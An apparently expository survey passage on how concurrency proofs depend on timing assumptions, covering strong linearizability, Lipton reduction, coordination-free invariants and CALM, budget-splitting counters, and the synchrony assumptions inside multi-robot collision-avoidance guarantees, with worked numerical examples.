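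*Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (Attiya, Enea and Welch, 2021) explains that linearizability preserves safety properties, which a single run can violate, but not hyperproperties, which concern the whole set of possible runs. Statements about probability are hyperproperties. For example, no single run can refute the claim that at most one run in a thousand ends in a collision. A proof of this claim for atomic objects may fail for linearizable implementations of them.

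### Schedulers that wait for a coin flip

Golab and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three agents, P, Q and R, that share a list containing one number for each of them. All the numbers start at 0. An agent can update its own number or scan the whole list. The agents run these programs at the same time:

- P scans the list once.
- Q sets its number to 6, flips a fair coin, and then sets its number to 8 or −8 depending on the result.
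- R sets its number to 2 and then to 0.

An adversarial scheduler tries to minimize the average sum of the numbers in P's scan. If scans and updates are atomic, R's updates don't help the scheduler, which can run both of them before P's scan or neither. A scheduler that can react to the coin before Q's next update should run P's scan before that update if the coin gives 8, and after it if the coin gives −8. The sum is then 6 or −8, with an average of −1. A weaker scheduler, which cannot intervene between the flip and the update, cannot get the average below 0.

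The result changes when a well-known linearizable algorithm replaces the atomic operations. To scan, an agent reads the list repeatedly until two consecutive readings agree. If it notices that another agent has made two updates in the meantime, it can instead return a scan by that agent. For this purpose, every update begins with a scan, and the agent publishes the result along with its new number. The scheduler can now proceed as follows:

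1. P reads the list for the first time and finds only zeros.
2. R sets its number to 2. It begins its second update with a scan, which gives a sum of 2, and then pauses before writing anything.
3. Q sets its number to 6, flips the coin, and sets its number to 8 or −8.
4. P reads the list again.
5. If the coin gave −8, P reads the list a third time while R is still paused. The last two readings agree, so P returns a sum of 2 − 8 = −6.
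6. If the coin gave 8, R finishes its update first. P's third reading reveals R's second update, so P returns R's scan, with a sum of 2.

The average is now −2. Both results are linearizable, because a sum of 2 is consistent with P scanning before Q's updates and a sum of −6 with P scanning after them. But P's scan is already under way when the coin lands, and even the weaker scheduler can choose the order afterwards.

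Another example from Golab and colleagues shows that a scheduler can benefit without seeing the coin flip. A register holds 1. One agent writes 2 and then, depending on a coin flip, either 0 or 2, while another agent reads the register once. If the register is atomic, the reader gets at least 1 on average. A linearizable version stores the number as a row of bits, and the position of the first 1 is the value. A read searches upward for the first 1, then checks back down for any lower 1 that has since appeared. The scheduler runs the upward search, which stops at position 1, then both writes, and then the downward check. The reader returns 0 if the last write was 0 and 1 otherwise, so the average falls to 1/2.

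Golab and colleagues propose a stricter condition, strong linearizability, which prevents the scheduler from choosing the order late. It requires a function f that maps every run to a matching one-at-a-time order of operations. If run e is the beginning of a longer run e′, then f(e) must be the beginning of f(e′). Later events can add operations to the end of the order but cannot change what is already there.

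The list algorithm fails this test. When Q flips the coin, it has already finished setting its number to 6, so the order must include that update. If P's scan comes before the update in the order, P cannot later return −6; otherwise, P cannot later return 2. Either way, one result of the coin flip leads to a contradiction.

A scheduler that sees every coin flip immediately has exactly the same power with strongly linearizable objects as with atomic ones, so bounds on probabilities carry over. No weaker condition guarantees this in general. Golab and colleagues prove that no equally general condition exists for a scheduler that cannot intervene between a coin flip and the same agent's next step.

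Strong linearizability is not possible in every system. Programmers can build any object in strongly linearizable form on processors with compare-and-swap, an instruction that updates a memory cell only if the cell still holds an expected value. But Attiya and colleagues report that when agents communicate by messages and may crash, they cannot implement even a simple shared register that is strongly linearizable.

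The paper illustrates the consequences with a short program. Agent 0 writes 0 to a register and agent 1 writes 1. Agent 1 then flips a coin and publishes the result. Agent 2 reads the register twice and then the coin. It loops forever if its first reading equals the coin and its second reading is the other number, and stops otherwise. With atomic registers, a scheduler can make agent 2 read 0 and then 1, or 1 and then 0, but it must choose the order before agent 1 flips the coin. Agent 2 therefore stops with probability at least 1/2.

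With ABD, a standard message-based register, the probability can drop to 0. An ABD operation queries the agents for the latest timestamp, waits for a majority to reply, and then sends out an update. The operation's place in the order is fixed when the query ends. The scheduler keeps agent 0's write and agent 2's first read waiting until the coin lands, and then chooses which replies reach them.

As a partial remedy, Attiya and colleagues have each operation repeat its query k times and pick one of the results at random. A single coin flip can overlap only one of the repetitions, and the operation may not pick that one. Suppose the program has n agents and makes at most r random choices, with r less than k. Let p₁ be the highest probability of a bad outcome that a scheduler can achieve with atomic objects, and p₂ the highest it can achieve with the original linearizable ones. With the repetitions,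 the probability of a bad outcome is at most

p₁ + [1 − ((k − r)/k)ⁿ⁻¹] × (p₂ − p₁).

In the example, n is 3, r is 1, p₁ is 1/2 and p₂ is 1.

| Repetitions of each query | Guaranteed probability that agent 2 stops |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.405 |
| 100 | 0.490 |

A closer analysis of this particular program raises the figure for two repetitions to 0.375. The general bound calls for many more repetitions in larger programs. With ten agents and 50 random choices, it requires about 4,300 repetitions of every query to guarantee removing nine tenths of the scheduler's extra advantage. The method also needs operations whose opening phase doesn't affect other agents, which rules out the usual queues and stacks.

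### Steps that can change places

Linearizability applies to operations on one object, but a designer may want to treat a longer block of steps as atomic. Lipton's *Reduction* (1975) provides a method for this, based on swapping neighboring steps by different agents. A step is a right mover if swapping it with another agent's step immediately after it never changes the result, and a left mover if the same is true of another agent's step immediately before it.

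In the following run, agent A pays a bill while holding a lock on the account. Agent B does unrelated work but sends its messages through the same channel as A.

| As it happened | After rearranging |
|---|---|
| A acquires the lock | B reads a map |
| B reads a map | B sends a message |
| A reads the balance | A acquires the lock |
| B sends a message | A reads the balance |
| A sends the payment | A sends the payment |
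| B sends another message | A writes the new balance |
| A writes the new balance | A releases the lock |
| B reads the map again | B sends another message |
| A releases the lock | B reads the map again |

Acquiring the lock is a right mover. While A holds the lock, B's next step cannot involve the lock, so B could equally have taken that step just before A acquired it. Releasing the lock is a left mover for the same reason. Reading and writing the balance can move in either direction, because no other agent touches the balance while A holds the lock. Sending the payment cannot move, because the order of messages on the shared channel matters.

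A block counts as atomic if it consists of right movers, then at most one step that cannot move, then left movers. The steps before the fixed step can move later and the steps after it can move earlier, until no other agent's step remains between them. Without the lock, A's check of the balance is not a right mover, because moving it after a payment by B would change the balance A finds.

The argument holds no matter how long A keeps the lock, provided every agent uses the lock whenever it accesses the balance. But if the lock expires after a fixed time, B can acquire it while A is still working. Their steps can then no longer be reordered, so the proof also requires bounded delay.

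An invariant proved for atomic blocks may also be false partway through a block. Between the payment and the update, for instance, the recorded balance is too high. This is harmless if every agent that reads the balance waits for the lock. But a brief violation of a physical rule, such as a minimum distance between vehicles, matters even if no other agent observes it.

Rearranging steps can also extend a proof about lock-step rounds to an asynchronous system. Elrad and Francez introduced the underlying idea, communication-closed layers, in 1982. In a protocol with communication-closed rounds, agents label each message with its round number and use it only in that round. An agent in round 5 discards late messages from round 4 and stores early messages from round 6.

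Suppose A has reached round 5 while B is still in round 4. Nothing A does in round 5 affects B's remaining steps in round 4, and A ignores any messages B sends in those steps. We can therefore reorder the run so that B's remaining round 4 steps come before A's round 5 steps. Repeating this produces a run in which all agents finish each round before any of them starts the next. Every agent still receives the same messages and makes the same decisions. So if no two agents decide differently in lock-step rounds, the same is true in the asynchronous system.

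A message that arrives after its round has ended has the same effect as a lost one. A lock-step proof therefore carries over only if it allows for lost messages instead of assuming that every message arrives within its round.

Rules about where agents are at the same moment do not carry over either. Suppose robot A is allowed to use a crossing in round 4 and robot B in round 5. In lock-step rounds, they never share it. In an asynchronous system, B can stop waiting for A's messages, move on to round 5 and enter the crossing while A is still in it. The robots can then collide even though each does exactly what it would do in some lock-step run.

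### Invariants that need no coordination

Making a concurrent run equivalent to turn-taking often requires agents to wait for each other, which is slow over long distances. Bailis and colleagues calculated that servers in Virginia and Oregon could commit only about 12 conflicting transactions per second, because each commit takes 83 milliseconds. With servers in eight locations around the world, the limit was slightly over 2 per second.

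Bailis and colleagues asked which invariants hold when servers never wait for one another. In their model, each server runs transactions on its own copy of the data, commits a transaction if the copy still satisfies the invariant, and merges its copy with the others later. A set of transactions is invariant confluent if two copies that start from the same state and run these transactions separately, staying valid throughout, always merge into a valid state. Bailis and colleagues prove that a system can keep every copy valid, respond to every request and eventually bring the copies together without coordination exactly when the transactions are invariant confluent.

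If the condition holds, each server can check its own copy and merge later. If it fails, two valid copies can merge into an invalid one. When the connection between the servers is down, neither receives the other's changes. Both must still respond, so both commit, and the merged state breaks the rule. The result assumes that each transaction is atomic on its own copy, but it does not require a limit on how long merging takes.

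To apply the test to the budget, suppose two copies of an account start at 100, the balance must not fall below zero, and merging adds up all the changes. If one copy records a deposit of 30 and the other a deposit of 50, the merged balance is 180, and deposits can never break the rule. If each copy instead records a withdrawal of 60, each has a valid balance of 40, but the merged balance is −20, so withdrawals need coordination. With an upper limit, such as a warehouse that holds at most 100 boxes, only additions need coordination.

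Other invariants depend on similar details of the operation.

| Invariant | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| No two records share an ID | Insert a record with a specific ID | No |
| No two records share an ID | Let each server pick an ID from its own range | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee to an existing department | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department | No |
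| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department and all its employees | Yes |

Bailis and colleagues also mention the rule that a database must always contain at least one user. Two transactions that each remove a different user can be valid alone but together leave no users. Two security robots would have the same problem if each could leave its post whenever its records listed the other as on duty.

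Many practical rules pass the test. TPC-C, a standard database benchmark that models a wholesale supplier, has twelve invariants, and ten need no coordination. The other two require consecutive order numbers. Bailis and colleagues built a prototype that coordinates only to assign those numbers, and only within a single server. It processed 12.7 million new orders per second on 200 servers, 25 times as many as earlier systems. But this approach protects only the invariants that the designers write down, while serializability also protects those they forgot to state, as long as each transaction preserves them when it runs alone.

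The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") gives a similar test for the outputs of a program. A program P is monotonic if more input never makes it withdraw an output, that is, if S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T). As Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019) explain in *Keeping CALM*, a program can run on several machines consistently (with outputs that do not depend on the order in which messages arrive) and without coordination if and only if it is monotonic.

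Hellerstein and Alvaro contrast two tasks that both involve following links between machines. Deadlock detection is monotonic because once a machine has detected that A and B are waiting for each other, information about other agents cannot change the conclusion that they are stuck. Garbage collection, which deletes data that nothing refers to, is not monotonic, because a report of a reference may still arrive. A machine must get information from all the others before it can safely delete anything. By the same reasoning, an agent can conclude from partial information that somebody has approved a plan, but not that nobody has objected.

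Designers can sometimes make a task monotonic. For example, several servers that store copies of an online shopping cart can avoid coordinating removals by recording them in a second list that only grows. Checkout is harder, because a server that processes it too early misses changes that arrive later. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a solution in which the customer's browser sends a list of all earlier changes with the checkout request, so each server can identify the messages it must wait for.

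The CALM theorem itself depends on timing, since its proof concerns asynchronous systems. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that in lock-step rounds with broadcasting, even some non-monotonic programs need no coordination. Every message sent in such a round arrives by the end of it, so if a message hasn't arrived by then, it wasn't sent in that round.

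Earlier proofs of the theorem mainly concerned database queries. In *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, Li and Lee (2025) prove a version for replicated objects in general. They also identify when copies that have received the same inputs must reach the same state. The grouping, order and repetition of merges must not matter, and writing an input to a copy must have the same effect as merging in a fresh copy that has received only that input. This condition ensures agreement but not safety, since two copies of an account can both show a balance of −20.

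*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks that permit more than one output for the same input. Such a task needs no coordination exactly when, whatever further input arrives, any outputs it permits at one point can grow into a common output that it permits later. For example, two agents that map different parts of a network can combine their maps into a larger one. But if two agents announce different leaders, no later output can agree with both. Choosing a leader is a commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out an alternative. Hellerstein also shows that invariant confluence is a special case of this condition.

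The new framework also exposed an error in an earlier paper by Bailis and colleagues on highly available transactions. The paper gave an algorithm that was supposed to guarantee "read committed", a weaker property than serializability, without coordination. The algorithm fixed each transaction's timestamp when the transaction began, so a transaction could read and overwrite a version of an item with a later timestamp than its own. The system would then place the new version before the one the transaction had read. Hellerstein repairs the algorithm by choosing the timestamp at commit, later than that of every version the transaction has read.

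An agent can commit to a choice without communicating if it is the only agent that can make that choice, because no other agent can then make a conflicting one. For instance, in a database where each item has a single owner, the owner can order the transactions on that item by itself.

### Splitting a budget in advance

Agents can also withdraw money without coordinating if each owns a share of the budget that no other agent can spend. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea in a data type called the Bounded Counter. In one example, a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, so there are 30 rights, each allowing one subtraction of 1. Three servers receive 10 rights each. Subtracting uses up a server's rights, and adding creates new ones.

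| Server | Initial share | Rights created | Rights used | Rights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The counter is now 40 + 1 − 11 = 30, which is 20 above the limit of 10, and the servers hold 20 rights between them. No server can spend more rights than it holds, so the counter cannot fall below 10, whatever order the operations happen in.

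Stale information is harmless here because only the server that holds rights can spend or transfer them, so its record always includes every reduction in its share. The record may not yet include rights that another server has sent, but this can only make the server's estimate of its share too low. The guarantee requires each server to check and spend its own rights in one atomic step, but messages between servers can take any length of time.

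Servers must coordinate again when a share runs out. Server 1 cannot subtract 6, even though 20 rights remain in total, unless another server transfers some to it. If the network is down, it must refuse the subtraction. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) describes the same trade-off for a health system's budget. Any site can record incoming payments at any time, but it can buy supplies on its own only while its share lasts. A poor split can also block a payment that the full budget would cover. If two agents each receive half of a budget of 100, neither can pay a bill of 60.

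*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that agents must split the budget in advance if they need to be able to spend while disconnected. Suppose one unit remains and belongs to no particular agent. If two disconnected agents are both allowed to spend it, both may do so, because neither can tell whether the other already has.

Returning unused shares creates another problem. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a coordinator is allowed to authorize two payments and gives agents A and B a share of one each. B makes its payment. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator waits, assumes that A has failed, and reassigns A's share to B, which spends it. A's original payment then goes through, making three payments on a budget of two, even though the shares added up correctly at every step.

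Because delays have no known limit, Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps the unit reserved until the coordinator has either a receipt or proof that the payment service never accepted the request and never will. Before providing this proof, the service must block any late request that relies on the old share. If neither arrives, the protocol can write the unit off but never reuse it.

The protocol must also prevent agents from counting the same money twice when they delegate work. If two agents each pass a reviewer a claim to the same 20 units, the reviewer has 20 units to spend, not 40. The protocol therefore tracks which units each agent holds as well as how many.

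Under these rules, crashes, repeated messages and unlimited delays cannot cause overspending. The proof assumes that every payment goes through the payment service, that the service enforces a maximum charge for each one, and that each agent's records change in atomic steps that survive a crash. It does not guarantee that bills get paid, because an agent that has used up its share and remains disconnected may have to refuse payments forever.

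## Timing assumptions inside collision-avoidance proofs

Robots can divide up space in advance, just as agents can split a budget so that each can spend without consulting the others. If each robot stays in a region that no other robot may enter, they cannot collide. But to reach their destinations, robots must redraw the regions as they move, and two robots that redraw a shared boundary at different times may have different locations for it.

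### Robots that divide the space between them

*Fast, On-line Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Vehicles Using Buffered Voronoi Cells* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method of buffered Voronoi cells. The robots exchange no messages. Each robot senses where the others are and computes the midline between itself and each of them (a plane in three dimensions). It then keeps its center on its own side of every midline, at least one robot radius away from it.

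Zhu, Brito and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells*, give the rule as a formula. If robots i and j are at pᵢ and pⱼ, and every robot has radius r, then robot i may go to any point p that satisfies

(pⱼ − pᵢ) · p ≤ (pⱼ − pᵢ) · (pᵢ + pⱼ)/2 − r‖pⱼ − pᵢ‖

for every other robot j. For two robots on a line, the one on the left may go no further than the midpoint minus r, and the one on the right no further than the midpoint plus r.

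The robots do not overlap because their centers are on opposite sides of the same line, each at least r from it, and so are at least 2r apart. Standing still is always allowed, because the centers of robots that do not overlap are already at least r from the midline. Zhu and colleagues note that the guarantee requires all robots to follow the rule and covers only single-integrator robots, which can change their velocity instantly. A robot with momentum might not be able to stop at the edge of its cell.

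The phrase "the same line" contains the timing assumption. The formula computes every cell from a single set of positions, p₁ to pₙ, so the argument applies only if all the robots have observed the same positions. Suppose two robots of radius 0.5 stand at 0 and 10. If they plan together, both find the midpoint at 5 and may move to 4.5 and 5.5, where they just touch. Now suppose the second robot is slow to set off.

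| Event | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Both observe | At 0, may go up to 4.5 | At 10, may go down to 5.5 |
| First robot moves | At 4.5 | Still at 10 |
| First robot observes again | May go up to 6.75 | Still plans to go to 5.5 |
| Both move | Heads for 6.75 | Heads for 5.5 |

The first robot's new midpoint is 7.25, halfway between 4.5 and 10, which gives it a limit of 6.75. The second robot is acting on a stale read and still uses the midpoint 5. If they move at the same speed, they touch when the first reaches 6.75 and the second reaches 7.75, even though each has stayed within the limit it computed. The second robot's plan takes it another 2.25 in the same direction.

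If the robots had taken turns, they would have been safe, because the second robot would have observed only after the first had stopped at 4.5, and its limit would have been 7.75. The guarantee therefore holds when robots move in lock-step rounds or one at a time, provided that each robot finishes its move before any robot observes again. It fails when one robot observes and moves while another is partway through its own cycle. The same kind of overlap caused robots to lose sight of each other in the counterexample to Ando's gathering algorithm.

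Şenbaşlar, Hönig and Ayanian (2023), in *RLSS*, state this assumption explicitly. Their planner replaces the midline with a separating line that accounts for the robots' shapes, but the safety argument is similar. They assume that all robots use the same replanning period and plan at the same instant, and that each one stays in its cell until the next round. In a footnote, they warn that robots close to each other can collide if they plan at different times. They suggest treating each robot as larger than it is, by an amount that depends on the longest planning lag.

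For two robots on a line, the necessary margin is easy to calculate. The midpoint between them moves by at most the average of the distances they travel. If their top speed is 2 meters per second, and any two plans in force at the same time use observations made at most 0.1 seconds apart, their midpoints differ by at most 0.2 meters. Each robot can compensate by staying another 0.1 meters back. The proof now assumes bounded delay instead of lock-step rounds, so it holds only if the bound does. Şenbaşlar and colleagues describe the longest lag as an empirical value, which means it has to be measured, and a lag longer than any measured could still cause a collision. Larger margins also keep robots out of narrow gaps they could safely pass through.

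Another remedy is to keep old boundaries in force. *DREAM* (Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme, 2023) has each robot store the past separating planes between itself and each teammate, so that the two always share at least one. In the example, the first robot would keep respecting the midpoint at 5 as well as the new one at 7.25 until it learned that the second had replanned. It would wait at 4.5, and the second robot could safely arrive at 5.5. Late or lost messages leave a robot with more boundaries to respect, which restricts its movement but does not endanger it, so this protection needs no limit on message delay. However, *DREAM*'s planner minimizes boundary violations without strictly forbidding them, so the argument covers only plans that violate none.

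The simplest solution is never to redraw the boundaries. *RoboCast* (2010) computes the cells once, from the robots' initial positions. This prevents collisions even in the fully asynchronous model of theoretical robotics, but it confines each robot to its original cell.

Newer work still builds the assumption into the model of motion. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, proves that drones using buffered Voronoi cells cannot collide as long as each drone's cell contains a position it can move to. The model allows for many kinds of trouble. Radio messages get lost, random disturbances push the drones off course, and an adversary may destroy any of them or add new ones without warning. But every drone moves according to the equation

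pᵢ(t + 1) = pᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t) + ηᵢ(t),

where uᵢ is the movement the drone chooses and ηᵢ is the disturbance. All drones share the same t, so each takes exactly one step per tick. The adversary can remove a drone but cannot make it a step late. Lost messages do not affect the guarantee, because the drones sense each other's positions directly, but the proof does not cover a drone that starts its move half a tick after its neighbors.

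### Agents that announce their trajectories

An agent can also tell the others exactly where it will be at each moment, instead of staying within a cell. The others then plan around its trajectory, and the agents don't have to plan at the same time. *MADER* (Tordesillas and How, 2020) uses this approach in a drone planner that it describes as asynchronous. In this literature, the word means that each agent starts and finishes planning on its own schedule. It does not mean that messages can take arbitrarily long, and the agents in *MADER* also share a common reference time.

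An agent plans in three stages:

1. During optimization, it looks for a trajectory that avoids all those to which the others have committed, as known when it starts. It stores any new ones that arrive in the meantime.
2. During the check, it tests its result against the newly arrived trajectories. If another one arrives during this test, the program sets a flag.
3. During the recheck, it looks at the flag. If no trajectory has arrived, it commits to its own and broadcasts it.

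If a stage fails or planning takes too long, the agent stays on its previous trajectory, which ends with the drone at a standstill.

The proof considers two cases. If an agent commits to a new trajectory, it has tested that trajectory against all the others. If it keeps its old trajectory, that trajectory was already free of collisions, and any agent that has committed since then has tested its own trajectory against it. So in any pair of trajectories, the one committed second has been tested against the first.

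This argument requires that one of any two commits comes first and is already known when the other takes place. Tordesillas and How therefore assume that messages arrive without delay and that two agents never commit at exactly the same time. They argue that because time is continuous, the probability of an exact tie is "essentially zero". The recheck must also be atomic, because a trajectory that arrived during it would require another recheck, and so on without end. They avoid this by reducing the recheck to a single comparison in the code, which they assume is too short for a trajectory to arrive while it runs.

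The argument about ties is reasonable when messages arrive instantly, but a delay turns the single forbidden instant into an interval. In the following sequence, messages take 50 milliseconds to arrive.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | A finds its flag clear, commits and broadcasts |
| 20 ms | B finds its flag clear, commits and broadcasts |
| 50 ms | A's trajectory reaches B |
| 70 ms | B's trajectory reaches A |

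B committed second, but it had not yet received A's new trajectory, so neither agent had checked its plan against the other's, just as if they had committed simultaneously. The same is true of any two commits less than 50 milliseconds apart. Each commit therefore has a 100-millisecond window centered on it in which another commit invalidates the argument.

Such coincidences are common in a busy group. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has nine others around it, each committing five times a second at random moments. Together they commit 45 times a second, or an average of 4.5 times in the 100-millisecond window. The probability of at least one commit in that window is 1 − e^(−4.5), or about 99 percent.

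| Message delay | Chance with one other agent | Chance with nine others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1 ms | 1% | 9% |
| 10 ms | 10% | 59% |
| 50 ms | 39% | 99% |

The result does not depend much on the commits being randomly timed. If each of the nine agents commits exactly every 200 milliseconds but starts at a random moment, each has an even chance of committing within the window, and the chance that all nine miss it is only 1 in 512.

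A coincidence leads to a collision only if the two new trajectories also bring the agents to the same place at the same time, and most pairs of agents are probably not heading for the same spot. Agents with conflicting trajectories will soon receive each other's messages and can plan again. But a new plan begins at a point further along the current trajectory, so it cannot prevent a collision before that point. If the planner finds no solution, the agent stays on its current trajectory, which is safe according to the proof but now leads to a collision. The calculation therefore shows how often the proof stops applying, not how often drones crash. *Robust MADER* (2023), a later version, has a proof that covers delays up to a known maximum.

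### Checks limited to nearby agents

In *MADER*, an agent needs the trajectory of every other agent that might cross its path. In a large group, some of those agents may be out of radio range. In *R3R*, Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) show how an agent can ignore all agents out of range and still be safe forever. They describe their algorithm as "fully asynchronous".

Each agent restricts its plans to a ball of radius R_plan around the point where it commits to them. Every plan ends in a backup maneuver that the agent can continue indefinitely, such as flying in a circle, and this must also fit inside the ball. An agent that finds no acceptable new plan carries on with its old one. If δ is the minimum distance between agents and R_comm is the radio range, the planning radius must satisfy

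R_comm = 3R_plan + δ.

To see where the 3 comes from, take one of the simulations by Vielmetti and colleagues, which uses a radio range of 16, a minimum distance of 0.5 and a planning radius of 5.16. Suppose agent 1 committed at position 0 and has since moved to −5.16, the left edge of its ball. Agent 2 now commits at 10.82, which is 15.98 away and within radio range. Agent 1 may later move as far right as 5.16 and agent 2 as far left as 5.66, which would leave them exactly 0.5 apart. If agent 2 had been any further away, they could never have come too close. One planning radius covers agent 2's future movement, another covers how far agent 1 can go beyond its starting point, and the third covers how far agent 1 may already have moved in the opposite direction.

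The safety theorem is proved by contradiction. Suppose two agents come closer than δ while following their committed trajectories. By the radius condition, they must have been in radio range when the later of the two committed. That agent therefore had the other's trajectory and tested its own against it, so the two cannot come closer than δ. A second theorem extends this to agents that keep replanning or join later. The proof is by induction over a sequence of updates. In each update, one agent joins or replans, and every agent is left with a valid trajectory.

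The first proof assumes "without loss of generality" that one agent commits before the other. This covers the reverse order but not a tie, in which neither agent would have tested its plan against the other's. A separate assumption excludes ties by requiring that no two agents within radio range update their trajectories simultaneously. The proof also assumes that communication is instantaneous and that neighbors can exchange unlimited information. Agents may therefore replan whenever they like, but neighbors must do so one at a time, and everyone in range must immediately know the result.

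Planning also takes time. The algorithm collects the neighbors' trajectories, searches for a plan and commits to it, but the proof treats these steps as a single instantaneous event. If a neighbor commits during the search, the agent's information is out of date even when messages are instantaneous. In the simulations, replanning took 1.4 milliseconds on average, and agents in a 32-agent run had an average of 4.7 neighbors each. If every neighbor commits five times a second at random moments, about 6 percent of commits fall within 1.4 milliseconds of a neighbor's. The rule against simultaneous updates must therefore treat the whole search as an atomic step, or some commits will be based on outdated information.

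Vielmetti and colleagues defend the rule as a mild assumption, given instantaneous communication. This is fair, because agents that can exchange any amount of information instantly could easily settle whose turn it is. But instantaneous communication is the stronger of the two assumptions. When messages take time, agents also need time to arrange turns, and two agents can each start an update before hearing that the other has started. A greater radio range would not help, since these agents are already in range of each other.

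The paper acknowledges the gap and suggests that a check-recheck scheme could relax the ban on simultaneous updates. It leaves imperfect networks for future work, with a planned extension that would model network uncertainty and provide probabilistic safety guarantees. Those would be weaker than the present theorem, which guarantees that agents never come too close.

### Waiting for acknowledgments

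Thirteen years before *R3R*, Bekris, Grady and colleagues (2012), in *Safe Distributed Motion Coordination for Second-Order Systems with Different Planning Cycles*, proved safety for robots whose messages may arrive late or never. Each robot divides time into its own planning cycles, which start at different times, differ in length and can change as the robots move. The robots have no common clock and do not know how far apart their clocks are.

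During each cycle, a robot follows one trajectory and plans the next. It pairs each plan with a contingency, such as braking to a halt, that would keep it safe forever after the planned cycle ends. It checks both against its neighbors' plans and contingencies and sends both to the neighbors. The robot carries out the plan only if every neighbor acknowledges it before the cycle ends. Otherwise it switches to the contingency from its previous plan, which the neighbors have already taken into account.

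Under this rule, a robot brakes if a message is late and it has heard nothing. In the same situation, an agent in *MADER* assumes that no message was sent and commits to its plan. If two neighbors send each other conflicting plans at the same moment, neither acknowledges the other's and both fall back on their contingency plans. A robot also falls back on its contingency plan if a message arrives during its final check, so the check does not have to be instantaneous.

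If B acknowledges A's plan but the reply never reaches A, A follows its contingency while B expects it to follow the plan. Bekris and colleagues handle this by requiring B to keep clear of both the plan and the contingency until it learns which one A has chosen. The proof uses induction over cycles to show that a robot's neighbors know every movement it might make next before they choose their own.

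Without a common clock, a robot can't tell when a neighbor will reach a given point on its trajectory. It must therefore treat two trajectories as incompatible if a robot at any point on one would hit a robot at any point on the other, even if they would be there at different times. Two cars whose routes cross would count as in conflict even if they reached the crossing a minute apart. The robots in *MADER* can share such a crossing because they have a common clock.

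The guarantee also makes several other assumptions:

- The robots begin in safe states, from which each has a contingency that is compatible with the others' movements.
- They follow their chosen trajectories perfectly.
- Each robot knows which others are in radio range, for instance by sensing them. Otherwise it could not notice that an acknowledgment was missing.
- There is a known upper limit on the length of a planning cycle.
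- The robots stay below a maximum speed that depends on this limit and on their radio range.

The speed limit is necessary because two robots may approach each other from just outside radio range. Bekris and colleagues allow each robot half of the available distance. It may travel for one full cycle before they make contact and for another while they exchange plans, and then it must brake. If δ is the longest cycle, E the radio range, S the robot's diameter, a its maximum deceleration and v its speed, the limit satisfies

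2vδ + v²/(2a) = (E − S)/2.

If robots 2 meters across have a radio range of 102 meters and decelerate at 5 meters per second squared, their maximum speed with cycles of up to 2 seconds is 10 meters per second. At that speed, each robot needs 40 meters for the two cycles and 10 for braking, which is half of the 100 meters between them.

| Longest planning cycle | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 14.5 m/s |
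| 2 s | 10 m/s |
| 5 s | 4.8 m/s |

The method therefore assumes a limit on how long the robots' own steps take, but not on how long their messages take. A robot must finish its check or switch to its contingency plan before the cycle ends, and the paper proposes an interrupt to enforce this. If a cycle ran too long, two robots could approach each other too fast to stop in time.

Lost messages reduce progress but not safety. A robot that never receives its acknowledgments never resumes its journey, and the paper states that robots are not guaranteed in general to reach their goals. An agreement protocol that waits for every agent's vote makes the same trade-off, but a vehicle cannot just wait where it is. It needs room to brake or circle, which the contingency reserves in advance.

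### Limits on how fast robots approach each other

Control barrier functions dispense with trajectories altogether and limit how quickly two robots may approach each other. Let h be the distance between them minus the minimum allowed distance, so they are safe as long as h is not negative. A controller enforces the condition

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The closer the robots are, the more slowly they may close the remaining gap. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero if h starts out positive.

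Two robots can enforce this condition separately by each taking a share of it. If one takes a fraction α and the other takes 1 − α, adding their local constraints gives back the condition for the pair. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more agile robots a larger share. It limits acceleration as well as speed, but the safety argument has the same structure.

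Adding the shares works only if both robots compute them from the same state. The theorem therefore assumes that all agents "simultaneously enforce" their constraints and that each robot has a control that satisfies them at every moment. In effect, the robots choose their controls simultaneously and continuously, always with access to each other's current state.

Suppose two robots have a gap of h = 4 meters, γ is 1 per second, and each takes half the responsibility. Each may then approach at up to 2 meters per second, and must slow down as the gap shrinks. The table below gives the gap if both robots stand still before the start and then always approach as fast as their readings allow.

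| Time | Gap with current readings | Gap with readings 1 s old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 m | 4 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.4 m | 2 m |
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 0 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.9 m | −1.5 m |

Both robots maintain full speed for the first second because their old readings still show a gap of 4 meters. They reach the minimum distance at the end of that second and keep approaching because their readings have only just begun to fall. Each robot correctly applies its half of the rule, but the two halves together no longer guarantee the condition at the current distance.

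Even robots with perfect sensors compute their controls at intervals, but the theorem requires the constraints to hold at every moment. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, robots with a top speed of 1 meter per second choose new controls every 0.05 seconds. Two robots driving straight at each other can get 0.1 meters closer in that time, so applying the theorem to the simulated robots would require a further argument about what happens between updates.

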